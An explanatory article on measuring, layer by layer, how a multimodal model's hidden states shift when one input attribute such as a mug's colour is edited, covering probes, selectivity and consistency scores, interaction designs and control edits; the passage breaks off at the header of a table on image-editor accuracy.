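# Testing whether a multimodal model has learned an attribute by changing its inputs and measuring each layer's response

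## The idea of the test and the parts of the model it examines

A multimodal model is a neural network that takes more than one kind of input, usually images or speech along with text, and responds in text. To find out whether such a model has learned an attribute, such as an object's colour or a speaker's tone of voice, researchers can ask it questions and grade the answers. They can also change the attribute in the input, keep everything else the same, and measure how much the model's internal state changes at each stage of the computation. The basic measurement requires no further training, only two inputs and a copy of the model whose internals can be inspected.

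A photograph of a red mug on a kitchen table and a copy with the mug recoloured blue form a matched pair, two inputs that should differ in only one factor. The shape, lighting, table and camera angle stay the same. The recolouring is an attribute edit, a change to the attribute under test. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) made similar pairs by outlining everyday objects with segmentation software and changing the hue inside each outline while keeping the texture and shading. This produced 575 recoloured objects, including a blue strawberry.

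### From photograph to answer

Vision-language models that generate text typically have three parts, which *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2024) lists as a vision encoder, a mapping network and a language model. The mapping network is also called the projector. In LLaVA, a family of open models used in much of this research, the encoder is CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions, and the projector is a small neural network.

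The encoder cuts the photograph of the red mug into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. It then revises these vectors in a series of steps called layers. Within a layer the patches exchange information, so the vector for a patch on the handle comes to reflect the body of the mug and the table behind it. A patch's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. The red and blue photographs at first differ only in the patches that cover the mug, but after one layer the vectors can differ at any patch, including those that show only the table.

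The projector converts the encoder's output into the format of the language model, which works on tokens. For text, tokens are words or pieces of words, each with its own vector. After the projector, the patches of the mug photograph are also tokens, in the same sequence as the words "What colour is the mug?" Yu and Lee (2025) report in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks* that an image takes up 576 tokens in LLaVA-1.5, each state holds 4,096 numbers, and the language model has 32 layers. Each layer therefore holds about 2.4 million numbers for the photograph. The model uses the state of the last token after the last layer to compute a score for every entry in its vocabulary, and it picks the first word of the answer from these scores. If the model answers correctly, that word is "red" for one photograph and "blue" for the other.

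The meaning of a difference in state depends on where in the sequence it is measured. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) explains that in most current models the image tokens come before the question. Causal masking lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so the states of the mug's image tokens are the same whatever the user asks. The last token of the question can draw on both the picture and the question. A difference between red and blue at the image tokens therefore reflects how the model represents the picture, while a difference at the last token has more to do with the answer to this question.

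The question should also stay the same, word for word, in both runs. Yu and Lee trained classifiers to recognise dog breeds from the last token's state under one fixed question. When they replaced the verb "show" with "feature", accuracy at layer 13 fell by about 40% on the same images. Wording can also affect the representation of the image. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) reports that later layers amplify whichever attribute of an object the prompt makes relevant. With a causal mask, the text can affect the image tokens only if it comes before them, so anyone running the test has to record the order of image and text along with the wording.

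### Comparing the two runs

In its simplest form the test goes like this. Run the model on the red mug and store the hidden state after every layer. Do the same with the blue mug. Then, at each layer, subtract one state from the other and take the length of the difference:

shift at layer *l* = ‖*h_l*(blue) − *h_l*(red)‖

Here *h_l* is the state after layer *l*, read at the same token in both runs or averaged over the same tokens. Suppose a state had three numbers instead of 4,096, and the red mug gave (0.2, 1.0, −0.5) and the blue mug (0.2, 0.4, 0.3). The difference is (0, −0.6, 0.8), with length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. The shift profile is a plot of the shift against layer depth. Since the model's weights are the same in both runs, the shift comes entirely from the changed pixels, apart from rounding error.

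Researchers more commonly study these hidden states with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict the attribute from a layer's state. Yu and Lee's classifiers were probes, one for each of the 32 layers. Measuring the shift requires only a matched pair, rather than the many labelled examples needed to train a probe, and gives a distance instead of an accuracy.

Probe results also show why the mug should be followed through all three parts of the model. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, fed greyscale photographs to a vision-language model, mPLUG-Owl, and used probes to try to identify the object in each one. Probes on its encoder did poorly, much worse than probes on the original CLIP encoder that its developers had started from. Accuracy was already far higher at the output of the component that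 links the encoder to the language model. Training had probably put the information into a form that a simple classifier could not read in the encoder, but someone who measured only the encoder would have reported that the information was lost.

### Where the method comes from

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, worked out an early measure of this kind, though they were after the opposite of a shift. They wanted to find units (single numbers in a layer's output) that respond to one feature and go on responding when the image moves or turns. For each unit they set a threshold so that it "fired" on about one random input in a hundred. They then found the inputs that drove the unit hardest, transformed them slightly, and counted how often it still fired. The score is

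*S* = *L* / *G*

where *L* is the firing rate on the transformed inputs and *G* the firing rate on random ones. With *G* at 0.01, the highest possible score is 100. The division is there for a reason. A unit that fires at everything is perfectly steady and perfectly useless, and its score is 1.

In a two-layer convolutional network, the score for striped patterns that slide sideways rose from 68.7 in the first layer to 95.3 in the second. The score for natural video of scenes rotating in depth rose from 10.7 to 19.3. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that some of the steadiness under sliding was built into the network's design. The scores of stacked autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reconstruct their own input, rose only modestly with depth.

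Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021) used nearly the same layer-by-layer comparison of original and altered inputs on text in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*. They swapped words in English sentences, ran both versions through BERT, a language model with 12 layers, and measured the distance between the two sets of states at every layer. Before measuring, they put the altered sentence's vectors back into the original word order, so that the distance would not simply reflect words having moved. They took the approach from cognitive neuroscience and psycholinguistics, where experimenters commonly alter a stimulus in a controlled way and record how the neural or behavioural response changes.

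Their study has a control worth copying. They compared swapping two whole phrases with swapping two stretches of the same length that were not phrases. The states shifted less when the phrases stayed whole, and because the lengths matched, the amount of disruption cannot easily explain the difference. They also swapped neighbouring words. The states shifted more when the two words were further apart in the sentence's grammatical tree, and this effect grew from earlier to later layers. In models with random weights, the size of the shift was constant across layers and types of swap, so the pattern in the trained models came from training rather than from the architecture.

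*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the same contrast to vision-language models. Using 40,000 images with five captions each, it compares the effect of rewording a caption with the effect of changing one word to alter an attribute. It measures how well the caption matches the image at the model's output, but not the states of the layers in between.

### What a shift profile can support

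Suppose the profile for the two mugs climbs steeply in the middle layers. People use plots like this to support three different claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

The most modest claim is that the layer distinguishes these two inputs. Any shift clearly above rounding error is enough to establish it, because the pixels differ and the network would have to cancel that difference exactly to produce equal states. Even the randomly weighted models of Alleman and colleagues registered the word swaps. Edits that have nothing to do with colour also move the states. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports a drift of 0.033 for a sideways shift of the image and 0.057 for a rotation, against 0.314 in its control comparison. A recoloured mug could produce a similarly small shift for equally trivial reasons.

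The stronger claim that the layer represents colour in general, across objects and scenes, needs evidence from more than one pair of mugs, however large the shift in the layer's response. The test must also cover other objects, such as cars and jumpers, and different lighting, such as daylight and lamplight. It must include two kinds of comparison edit. Nuisance edits change something other than colour by a similar amount, and null edits pass the picture through the editing process without changing its content.

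The same requirement applies to probes, and Chen and colleagues met it by testing their probe on kinds of object it had not been trained on. They collected 708 kinds of object, each with one typical colour, and held back a fifth of them in each round of training. On ordinary colour photographs, a probe using the best layer of DINOv2, a stand-alone vision encoder, named the right colour for 77.0% of the unseen kinds. Always guessing the most frequent colour would have scored about 14%, so this is decent evidence that the probe had learned something general. But when they removed the colour from the photographs and evened out the brightness, the probe still scored 43.8%, so it must have relied on other aspects of how objects such as lemons and daffodils look. A probe's colour score on such objects can therefore partly reflect what kind of object is in the picture. Objects that come in many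 colours, such as mugs, are better for this test than objects with one typical colour, such as strawberries.

Neither kind of evidence shows that the model uses its representation of colour to answer, which is the claim that people usually care about most. The gap between holding information and using it can be very large. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained the same kind of probe at successive points in LLaVA-1.5 to identify dog breeds, and set the results beside the model's own answers:

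| Where they measured | Dog breeds correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Encoder output | 91.9 |
| Projector output | 88.7 |
| Language model output | 25.9 |
| The model's written answer | 19.9 |

Chandhok and colleagues also trained probes on shuffled labels to check that the original probes were using information in the states and not just memorising the training examples. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, report a similar gap on other visual tasks, where models often answer no better than chance. The two groups disagree on where the problem arises, since Fu and colleagues' probes stayed about as accurate as the vision encoder at every layer. They may disagree because Fu and colleagues probed the visual representations, while Chandhok and colleagues averaged over the language model's output tokens.

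There is a similar gap for colour. When PaliGemma was shown greyscale photographs, a probe on its language-model layers recovered the typical colour of 43.2% of objects, but the model got 4.1% right when asked for that colour in one word. Chen and colleagues warn that such answers also reflect response and formatting habits, so unused knowledge does not account for all of the difference.

Veikherman and colleagues estimate how often a model answers wrongly even though its internal states contain the evidence it needs, for example when it calls a red traffic light green. Across questions about colour, material and shape, they estimate that this evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. Increasing the models' attention to the object in question corrected 25.2% of the errors where their probe had found the evidence and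 12% of those where it had not. They had predicted a difference in this direction, but about three quarters of the errors that should have been fixable remained.

Whether a model uses colour also depends on the question. Golovanevsky and colleagues showed LLaVA-Next their recoloured objects and asked questions such as "What color is this strawberry?" The model named the colour in the picture 81.7% of the time. When they asked instead what colour most strawberries are, accuracy was 84.2% with normal pictures and 37.9% with recoloured ones, so the colour in the picture affected answers that should not have depended on it. A claim that a model uses colour must therefore specify the question. It also needs support from an experiment that changes the model's internal states, such as activation patching, which copies a state from the blue-mug run into the red-mug run to see whether the answer changes.

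## Stating what a layer should respond to

The claim that a layer "reacts only to colour" can mean that nothing else affects the layer's state, that colour affects it more than other things do, or that the same colour change affects it the same way in every picture. A layer can satisfy one of these and fail the others, so the tester has to choose among them before measuring.

### Three versions of the claim

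Describe each input by the attribute under test, *a*, and the nuisance factors, *n*. For the mug, *a* is its colour and *n* is everything else about the photograph, such as the lighting and the table. The state of a given layer is then *h*(*a*, *n*). An attribute edit takes *a* to *a′*, and a nuisance edit takes *n* to *n′*. Applied to the same base photograph, they produce two shifts:

attribute shift *s_a* = ‖*h*(*a′*, *n*) − *h*(*a*, *n*)‖

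nuisance shift *s_n* = ‖*h*(*a*, *n′*) − *h*(*a*, *n*)‖

These formulas use the length of the difference, though other distances can take its place.

Strict invariance requires *s_n* = 0 for every nuisance edit. The excess shift,

*E* = *s_a* − *s_n*

then equals the whole attribute shift. *E* must also be above zero, which rules out a layer that gives the same state for every photograph.

Relative selectivity only requires colour to matter more than the nuisance factor does. The ratio

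*R* = *s_a* / *s_n*

has to exceed 1. That is the same condition as *E* > 0, but a ratio has no units, which helps when comparing layers whose states differ in overall size.

Directional consistency concerns which way the state moves. Make the same attribute edit, say red to blue, on several base photographs, and call the difference vector for photograph *i*

*d_i* = *h*(*a′*, *n_i*) − *h*(*a*, *n_i*)

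The score is the mean cosine between these vectors over all pairs of photographs:

*C* = mean of cos(*d_i*, *d_j*) for *i* ≠ *j*, where cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If recolouring the mug moves the state by (0, −0.6, 0.8) and recolouring a jumper moves it by (0, −0.3, 0.4), the cosine between the two shifts is 1, even though the second is half as long.

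### Why strict invariance almost never holds

A visible edit changes pixels, whatever it means. Dimming the kitchen lamp leaves the mug's glaze as it was, but it changes the pixels all over the mug. The light that a surface sends to the eye is a product, which *A neural field model for color perception unifying assimilation and contrast* (2018) writes for each wavelength λ as

*C*(λ) = *P*(λ) · *R*(λ)

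Here *C* is the light sent to the eye, *P* is the power of the light falling on the surface and *R* is the share that the surface reflects. These letters are unrelated to the scores above. A surface that reflects 80% of the light under a lamp at half power gives a single pixel the same value as one that reflects 40% at full power. A layer therefore can't recover the surface colour from that pixel without also using its surroundings, and the earliest layers have used little information from them.

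The first layer's response therefore changes when the lighting changes. Later layers' responses usually change too, because most of these models are transformers. Each layer in a transformer adds its output to the state it receives, so an early difference tends to persist.

Invariance to lighting is better treated as a matter of degree. *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy* describes networks trained to name surface colours from the Munsell system, a standard catalogue of colour samples. In tests on 330 of these colours, each under five different lights, colour constancy (how stable the colour response stays when the light changes) rose steadily through the layers. Those networks had to learn constancy to do their task, but training a general vision-language model requires it less, so a nuisance shift above zero in one of its layers is poor evidence that the layer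 ignores colour.

### What a ratio of shifts leaves open

Relative selectivity is a more realistic standard, but a layer can meet it without encoding colour. Suppose a layer registers only whether something in the picture has an unusual colour. Recolouring a red strawberry blue changes the layer's state a lot, and dimming the light hardly changes it, so *R* is high. But the layer would be in the same state for a blue strawberry as for a purple one.

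Directional consistency detects a layer that responds to how odd an object looks rather than to its colour, provided the base photographs are well chosen. For example, a red-to-blue edit makes an ordinary strawberry look odd, but it makes a blueberry that was previously recoloured red look ordinary again. In a layer that responds to oddness, the two difference vectors therefore point in opposite directions and their cosine is −1. In a layer that codes colour, the cosine would be close to 1.

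The ratio also depends heavily on the nuisance edits in its denominator, as Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) show for text-only language models in *Invariant Atoms*. They started from 1,400 sentences and had a language model write about 24 rewordings of each, such as formal, casual and passive versions, and about 21 variants with a different meaning. They ran all of these through seven models and recorded the last token's state at one layer. They then trained 256 directions in that layer, the "atoms" of the title, to reproduce the shifts from meaning changes while responding as little as possible to rewordings.

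Their selectivity ratio, S/T, compares squared shifts along those directions:

S/T = mean over meaning changes of ‖*A*ᵀ*d*_meaning‖² / (average ‖*A*ᵀ*d*_wording‖² for the same sentence)

The columns of *A* are the 256 directions, so *A*ᵀ*d* lists how far a difference vector *d* extends along each of them. Because the shifts are squared, a ratio of 4 corresponds to a shift about twice as long.

The learned directions scored between 1.05 and 2.05 on variants not used in training. Random directions scored between 0.57 and 0.86, so along those directions, rewording a sentence had more effect than changing its meaning. The rewordings often replaced most of the sentence, while the meaning changes could be a single word, so the low scores do not show that these layers respond more to style than to content.

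Ahtesham and Zhong also ran a smaller test on 210 pairs in which both kinds of edit were minimal and similar in wording. Random directions scored 1.32 on Qwen and 1.54 on Mistral, compared with 1.61 and 1.68 for the learned directions. Matching the edits more closely had raised the random directions' scores from well below 1 to well above it and removed most of the learned directions' advantage. A ratio above 1 therefore means little unless the reader knows how large the nuisance edits were and what random directions score on the same pairs.

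The ratio also varied with the kind of meaning that changed:

| Change of meaning | DeepSeek | Qwen | LLaMA | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Attribute | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Relation | 0.81 | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.27 |
| Intent | 0.84 | 1.21 | 1.57 | 1.56 |
| Quantity | 0.91 | 1.53 | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| Time | 1.46 | 1.66 | 2.32 | 2.05 |
| Negation | 1.69 | 3.57 | 3.80 | 4.82 |

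Attributes, the subject of most tests of this kind, rank second from the bottom and score below 1 in all four models. Ahtesham and Zhong attribute this to overlap with changes in wording. Swapping "dolphins" for "whales" replaces one content word with another, as many paraphrases do, so directions trained to be insensitive to paraphrase will also be partly insensitive to the swap. A negation keeps nearly all the words but reverses a logical relation, which paraphrases never do.

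The explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. In the smaller test, where every meaning change replaced only a word or short phrase, entity swaps still scored 0.65 to 1.15, while predicate swaps, such as "hunting" for "sleeping", scored 2.26 to 4.02. The similarity of the two meanings may also matter, since dolphins and whales have much in common. In either case, a layer can distinguish colours well and still have a low ratio for a colour word.

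Very high ratios also need checking. At layer 4 of Gemma, the ratio reached 14.03 because the rewordings caused very little shift along the learned directions, and Ahtesham and Zhong do not count this as better selectivity. Averaging the ratios makes the problem worse. If two base inputs each have a squared attribute shift of 1, and their squared nuisance shifts are 1 and 0.01, the mean of their ratios is 50.5, while the ratio of the totals is about 2. It is safer to report the attribute shift and the nuisance shift separately, next to any ratio.

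### Crossing colour with lighting

A single attribute edit and a single nuisance edit give only one shift each. A two-by-two design also shows whether the response to colour depends on the lighting. It takes four photographs: the red mug in daylight, the blue mug in daylight, the red mug in lamplight and the blue mug in lamplight. Besides the four shifts between neighbouring photographs, they yield an interaction:

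*I* = [*h*(blue, lamp) − *h*(red, lamp)] − [*h*(blue, day) − *h*(red, day)]

The effect of recolouring in lamplight minus its effect in daylight is zero if the colour edit adds the same vector to the state under both lights.

The table gives the results for idealised layers in which every code has strength 1. The layer that codes colour has the value 0 for a red mug and 1 for a blue one. The layer that codes colour and lighting separately has one number for each. Interactions can take more than one form, so two of the layers code interactions. One responds only to a blue mug in lamplight. The other codes whether the mug's tint matches the light's, with daylight treated as bluish and lamplight as reddish.

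| What the layer codes | Colour shift, daylight | Colour shift, lamplight | Lighting shift, red mug | Lighting shift, blue mug | Length of *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lighting | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both separately | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction: blue mug in lamplight | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction: matching tints | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A layer that codes both separately has an excess shift of 0 and a ratio of 1, so it fails the test of relative selectivity. But its directional consistency is 1, the maximum, and any later layer could read the mug's colour directly from it. Requiring *R* > 1 would therefore exclude a very useful layer.

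The four shifts have the same lengths in a layer that responds to matching tints as in a layer that codes the two tints separately. The layers differ only in the interaction or, equivalently, in the cosine between the shifts caused by recolouring the mug under each light. In the matching layer this cosine is −1, because recolouring the mug moves the state up in daylight and down in lamplight. Detecting this difference later requires storing the shift vectors, not only their lengths.

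Both the colour-only pattern and the pattern with separate codes are realistic. *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (2026) reviews evidence that people recognise object colours reliably under changing light but judge the colour of the light itself poorly. The network in that study likewise predicts the surface reflectance at each pixel without first estimating the illumination, so a layer can evidently represent colour well without representing lighting well.

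An interaction above zero can result from a change in scale alone. Suppose two surfaces reflect 20% and 80% of the light. At full power their pixel values are 0.2 and 0.8, and at half power they are 0.1 and 0.4. The effect of changing the surface falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so there is an interaction, but the effect keeps its direction. On a logarithmic scale the product of light and reflectance becomes a sum, so the effect is log 4 under both lights and the interaction disappears. When *I* is large but the two colour vectors have a cosine near 1, the lighting has changed the strength of the colour response but hardly changed its direction.

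The same design works with other nuisance factors. For instance, the layer that registers unusual colours responds to an interaction between colour and kind of object. Crossing red and blue with strawberry and blueberry would reveal that interaction, but crossing the two colours with lighting would not.

### How far a direction carries over

Four photographs of one mug can show that a colour direction stays the same when the lamp changes. It is harder to show whether it also stays the same when the object changes, and for most attributes the answer depends on the model. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested 46 vision encoders on ten attribute changes, including two to three, clean to dirty and bright to dark. They sorted the images into "regimes" that look quite different. For numbers, the regimes were handwritten digits, raised fingers,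 dots and rendered objects.

Their score compares each difference vector with the mean of all the others:

DC = mean over *k* of cos(*d_k*, mean of *d_j* for *j* ≠ *k*)

When comparing a vector with the mean, leaving that vector out of the mean matters in small samples. For example, four unrelated vectors of equal length, all at right angles to one another, each have a cosine of 0.5 with the mean of all four, but 0 with the mean of the other three. To test whether a direction carries over, Sonthalia and colleagues compared the mean vector from one regime with the individual vectors from another. As a baseline, they used difference vectors between randomly paired images.

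Within a regime, 99.1% of 2,530 tests came out above the baseline, compared with only 52.2% of 13,984 tests across regimes. The across-regime figure was 99.3% for dog to horse and 94.6% for young to old, where shape or wrinkles give similar clues in every regime. It was 46.9% for two to three and 18.3% for dry to wet. A test confined to mugs could therefore find a "colour direction" that works very well for mugs but not for cars.

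The type of training made a large difference. An encoder trained on labelled images did no better than the baseline in 8 of the 12 comparisons between number regimes, while CLIP beat it in all 12. But CLIP's cosines were only 0.08 to 0.29 across regimes, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within them. The cross-regime cosines are reliably above chance, but most of each shift is in a different direction.

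Some of that gap may come from how the inputs were paired. Sonthalia and colleagues matched images rather than editing them. They paired each handwritten 2, for example, with a 3 whose state was close to it, so style and stroke width could differ as well. Pairing does not affect the mean difference vector, but *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that it does change the cosines. Pairing a red mug with a blue car would add the difference between mugs and cars to every vector and lower the score even in a layer that codes colour perfectly. The scores also come from each encoder's final output, so they do not show at which depth the regimes begin to share a direction.

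### Requiring the right response in both directions

A stricter test checks whether units chosen in advance respond in a particular way. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built one for sparse autoencoders in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that re-express a model's state as a combination of a few active units from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each unit stands for something recognisable, such as a striped belly.

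The test has two stages. Klotz and colleagues first use ordinary photographs with human annotations to find the units that are active when an attribute is present, usually allowing up to three units per attribute. Then they edit one attribute in a photograph and check those units again. An attribute counts as "on" if at least one of its units is active. For each pair of images,

δ_add = (on after the edit) − (on before), for the attribute that the edit adds

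δ_rem = (on after the edit) − (on before), for the attribute that the edit removes

with on = 1 and off = 0. Averaging over all pairs gives Δ_add and Δ_rem, and the Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Suppose an edit changes a bird's breast from plain to spotted. If the units for "spotted" switch on and those for "plain" switch off, the pair contributes 1 − (−1) = 2, the maximum. Units that stay on throughout contribute 0, and units that respond in the opposite direction make the score negative.

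The second stage identifies units whose activity only correlates with an attribute. One unit matched to "sports ball" was most active on four tennis photographs, including one with no visible ball. Removing the ball from a tennis photograph leaves the court and the player, so a unit that had learned "tennis" would stay active and score zero.

An image-editing model produced the two sets of pairs. The bird set, synCUB, has 2,933 pairs covering 43 attributes such as breast pattern. The set of everyday scenes, synCOCO, has 2,534 pairs in which one kind of object disappears. It has no additions, so Δ_add is set to 0 and the maximum is 1. Klotz and colleagues estimate that at most about 10% of the bird edits are still faulty.

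Klotz and colleagues trained autoencoders on the final states of CLIP and DINOv2. With CLIP, TAPAScore separated real structure from chance, falling to nearly zero for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations, while an established measure of whether units have a single meaning hardly changed. On the bird images with CLIP, larger dictionaries of one common type, TopK, matched the annotations better up to 2,048 units, but their TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped sharply. A larger dictionary makes it easier to find a unit that correlates with an attribute without responding to it.

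Because the score treats each unit as only on or off, it can miss a real response. A unit that rises from barely active to strongly active counts as unchanged.

TAPAScore also has no nuisance term, so it is closer to a signed attribute shift than to an excess shift. Klotz and colleagues check separately how often an edit disturbs attributes it should have left alone. The units for those attributes switched on or off in 21% of cases on the bird images and 12% on the everyday scenes. They consider these rates low. Random switching in both directions would largely cancel out in the signed average, so it need not inflate the score. But when an edit to a bird's breast also flips about one in five of its other attributes, the response is hardly confined to the attribute under test, even if some flips come from faulty edits.

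## Making matched inputs and control edits

Flaws in the input pairs affect all of these scores. If the software that turned the mug blue also sharpened its outline, the shift includes a response to sharpening, and the tester can subtract that part only after measuring it with a control edit.

### Four ways to make a pair

Rendered scenes offer the tightest control. A graphics program builds the kitchen from a file that lists every object, material and lamp, so the tester can change the colour of the mug's glaze and render the scene again with the camera and table unchanged. Most unintended changes come from the physics of the scene. A blue mug reflects a little blue light onto the tablecloth, and some edits have much larger side effects. The Pendulum images in *Causal-Adapter* (2026), a study of image edits that follow cause and effect, show a lamp, a pendulum and the pendulum's shadow.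 Moving the lamp doesn't move the pendulum but changes the length and position of the shadow, so a layer whose response changes may be responding to the lamp or the shadow. Many renderers also leave random speckle, which differs between two runs unless the tester fixes the random seed.

Rendering works well for attributes such as position and number, and for experiments that cross several factors, because it can produce every combination. But vision-language models learn mostly from photographs, so a result from rendered mugs needs to be repeated with photographs of real ones.

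Edited photographs keep the texture and clutter of a real kitchen. Golovanevsky and colleagues used the simplest method, which is to change the hue inside an outline and leave every pixel outside it untouched. Changing the hue can also change the brightness inside the outline. A typical pixel on the red mug might have red, green and blue values of (180, 40, 40), on a scale up to 255. Swapping the red and blue values gives (40, 40, 180). The eye is less sensitive to blue than to red, and by a standard weighting the pixel's brightness falls from 82 to 56, so the blue mug is also darker. Editing in a colour space that separates lightness from hue, such as CIELAB, avoids most of this change in brightness.

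Generative editors are neural networks that redraw a photograph from a written instruction, such as "make the mug out of glass". They are cheap to run. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) reports 5,079 attempts at changing a single object or attribute, of which 4,396 succeeded. The attempts took about 17 hours and cost 643 yuan. But an editor may also redraw parts of the picture that it should have left alone. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows an editor that unintentionally beautified a person in one picture and moved an elephant in another. *SR-Edit* (2026) measures such changes with SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. Outside the region that was supposed to change, Qwen-Image-Edit scored 0.87, or 0.94 with an added step that finds the region and protects the rest. For colour, outlining the object and changing its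 hue is the better choice. Generative editors are worth the extra checking for attributes such as material, which no colour tool can alter.

For tone of voice, the usual pair is one sentence spoken in two styles, as in the Expresso recordings, where the same speakers read the same text in several styles. The words stay fixed, and so do the speaker and the microphone if both recordings come from one session. Loudness, pitch and speed still differ, but they are part of what makes a voice sound angry, so removing those differences completely would remove much of the attribute. The tester can instead change the volume or speed of a neutral recording and measure how much of the change in the layer's response this reproduces. A second neutral take shows how much the response changes when the speaker merely repeats the sentence. Slower speech takes up more tokens, so the tester can't compare the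 recordings token by token and has to average over each one or align them word by word.

Rewritten captions are the easiest matched pairs to make and inspect, since the tester can change one word and see that the others are the same. But the new word may be rarer or less plausible than the old one, or may split into more tokens and shift the position of every later word. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (Le, Lal and Howard, 2023) replaced one noun in each caption with a word generated by a language model, kept captions that were similar to the original but not too similar, and chose the one that a second language model scored as most natural. Sometimes both captions still fitted the picture for the new caption, as when "girls" replaced "kids". Caption pairs are suitable for testing how a model handles colour words, but they don't show whether it can detect colour in an image.

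### What each control rules out

A null edit tests whether the editing process itself caused the shift. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used Qwen-Image-Edit to remove an object from each of 500 pictures. For the null edit, it prompted the same editor to preserve the content of those pictures. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tested model's answer probabilities moved by 0.035 after the null edit and by 0.061 more than that after object removal. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, they moved by 0.079 after the null edit and by 0.060 more than that after object removal.

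The study concludes that editing artefacts alone don't explain the effect of removing an object, and its confidence intervals support that. But the null edit produced over a third of the raw effect in the first case and more than half in the second, though some of the second figure may be random variation in the reasoning. Reporting only the object-removal results would have overstated the effect by a factor of about 1.6 in the first case and 2.3 in the second.

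A nuisance edit of similar size tests whether the layer responds to any change that big. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses unusually careful controls for medical scans. The attribute edit erases a lesion. One control uses the same tool to erase a patch of the same shape elsewhere in the scan. Because the edit's location might also matter, another control edits a ring of tissue around the lesion and leaves the lesion itself unchanged. The study also tests with held-back editing tools, so that the result doesn't depend on traces left by one tool. Physicians check the scans without knowing which version they are looking at.

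Rewriting a sentence without changing its meaning shows how much of a shift comes from wording. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that such rewrites strongly altered the layout of a language model's internal states, sometimes more than changes of meaning did. It cautiously concludes that its edits do not isolate meaning from surface form. This fits the low ratios that Ahtesham and Zhong found for attribute words, and it suggests that a meaning-preserving rewrite of a caption should replace about as many words as the attribute edit does.

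Changing "red mug" to "blue mug" in a caption makes it disagree with the picture, and a layer might respond to the disagreement rather than to colour. An unrelated input, such as a caption about something else or a photograph of a street in place of the mug, helps to check for this because it also creates a mismatch. If the shift after the colour edit is the same fraction of the unrelated shift at every layer, say 5%, the profile gives no reason to think that any layer is especially sensitive to colour. A close control is still necessary, because an unrelated input is too easy to tell apart from the original. Le and colleagues found that CLIP and two other models separated random image-caption pairs by much wider margins than pairs that differed in one noun.

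### The full set for the red and blue mug

Each row of the table starts from the question "What colour is the mug?" and a photograph of a red mug on a kitchen table with a red tea towel beside it.

| Input | What the tester changes | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute edit | Mug's hue, red to blue | |
| Null edit | Nothing, but the mug goes through the same outline and colour tool | Editing artefacts |
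| Nuisance edit, same area | Mug darkened to half strength | Number of pixels changed |
| Nuisance edit, same pixel distance | Mug and surroundings darkened | Total size of the change |
| Same edit elsewhere | Tea towel's hue, red to blue | Blue anywhere in the picture |
| Rewrite | Question becomes "Which colour is the mug?" | Wording |
| Unrelated input | Photograph of a street, same question | General mismatch |

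We use two darkening edits because a single one cannot match the recolouring in both the number of pixels changed and the total distance. Recolouring a pixel from (180, 40, 40) to (40, 40, 180) changes it by √(140² + 140²), or about 198. Darkening it to half strength changes it by about 94, and even making it black changes it by only about 189. To reach the same total distance as the recolouring, the half-strength edit has to darken about 4.4 times as many similar pixels, because the total distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel distances.

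The tea towel is a control for the claim that a layer represents the colour of the mug. If that claim is true, the layer should respond less to the towel than to the mug. The towel is not a control for the broader claim that the layer represents colour, because a strong response to the towel would support that claim.

Rewriting the question is a useful control only for states that the question can affect. When the image comes first, the question can't affect the image tokens' states, so the rewrite is a control only for the last token.

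If every original photograph showed a red mug, every blue mug would be in an edited picture, and a layer that detected editing would separate the colours perfectly. Half of the originals should therefore show blue mugs. It also helps to measure the attribute shift from the null-edited photograph, so that both images in the pair have been through the editing tool.

### Auditing the pairs

*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) compares methods for making counterfactual images, which show how a picture would look if one thing about it were different. Three of its criteria apply directly here. Effectiveness is whether the edit made the intended change, minimality is whether it left everything else alone, and composition is whether a null intervention, the generator's equivalent of a null edit, returns the original picture. The paper also scores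 realism, which matters here because a mug's odd appearance could itself change a layer's response.

Effectiveness needs checking even with leading commercial editors. *Causal-Adapter* used classifiers to score three of them on photographs of faces:

| Editor | Age correct after age edit (%) | Gender correct after gender edit (%) | Beard correct after beard edit (%) | Gender still correct after beard edit (%) |
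|---|---|---|---|---|
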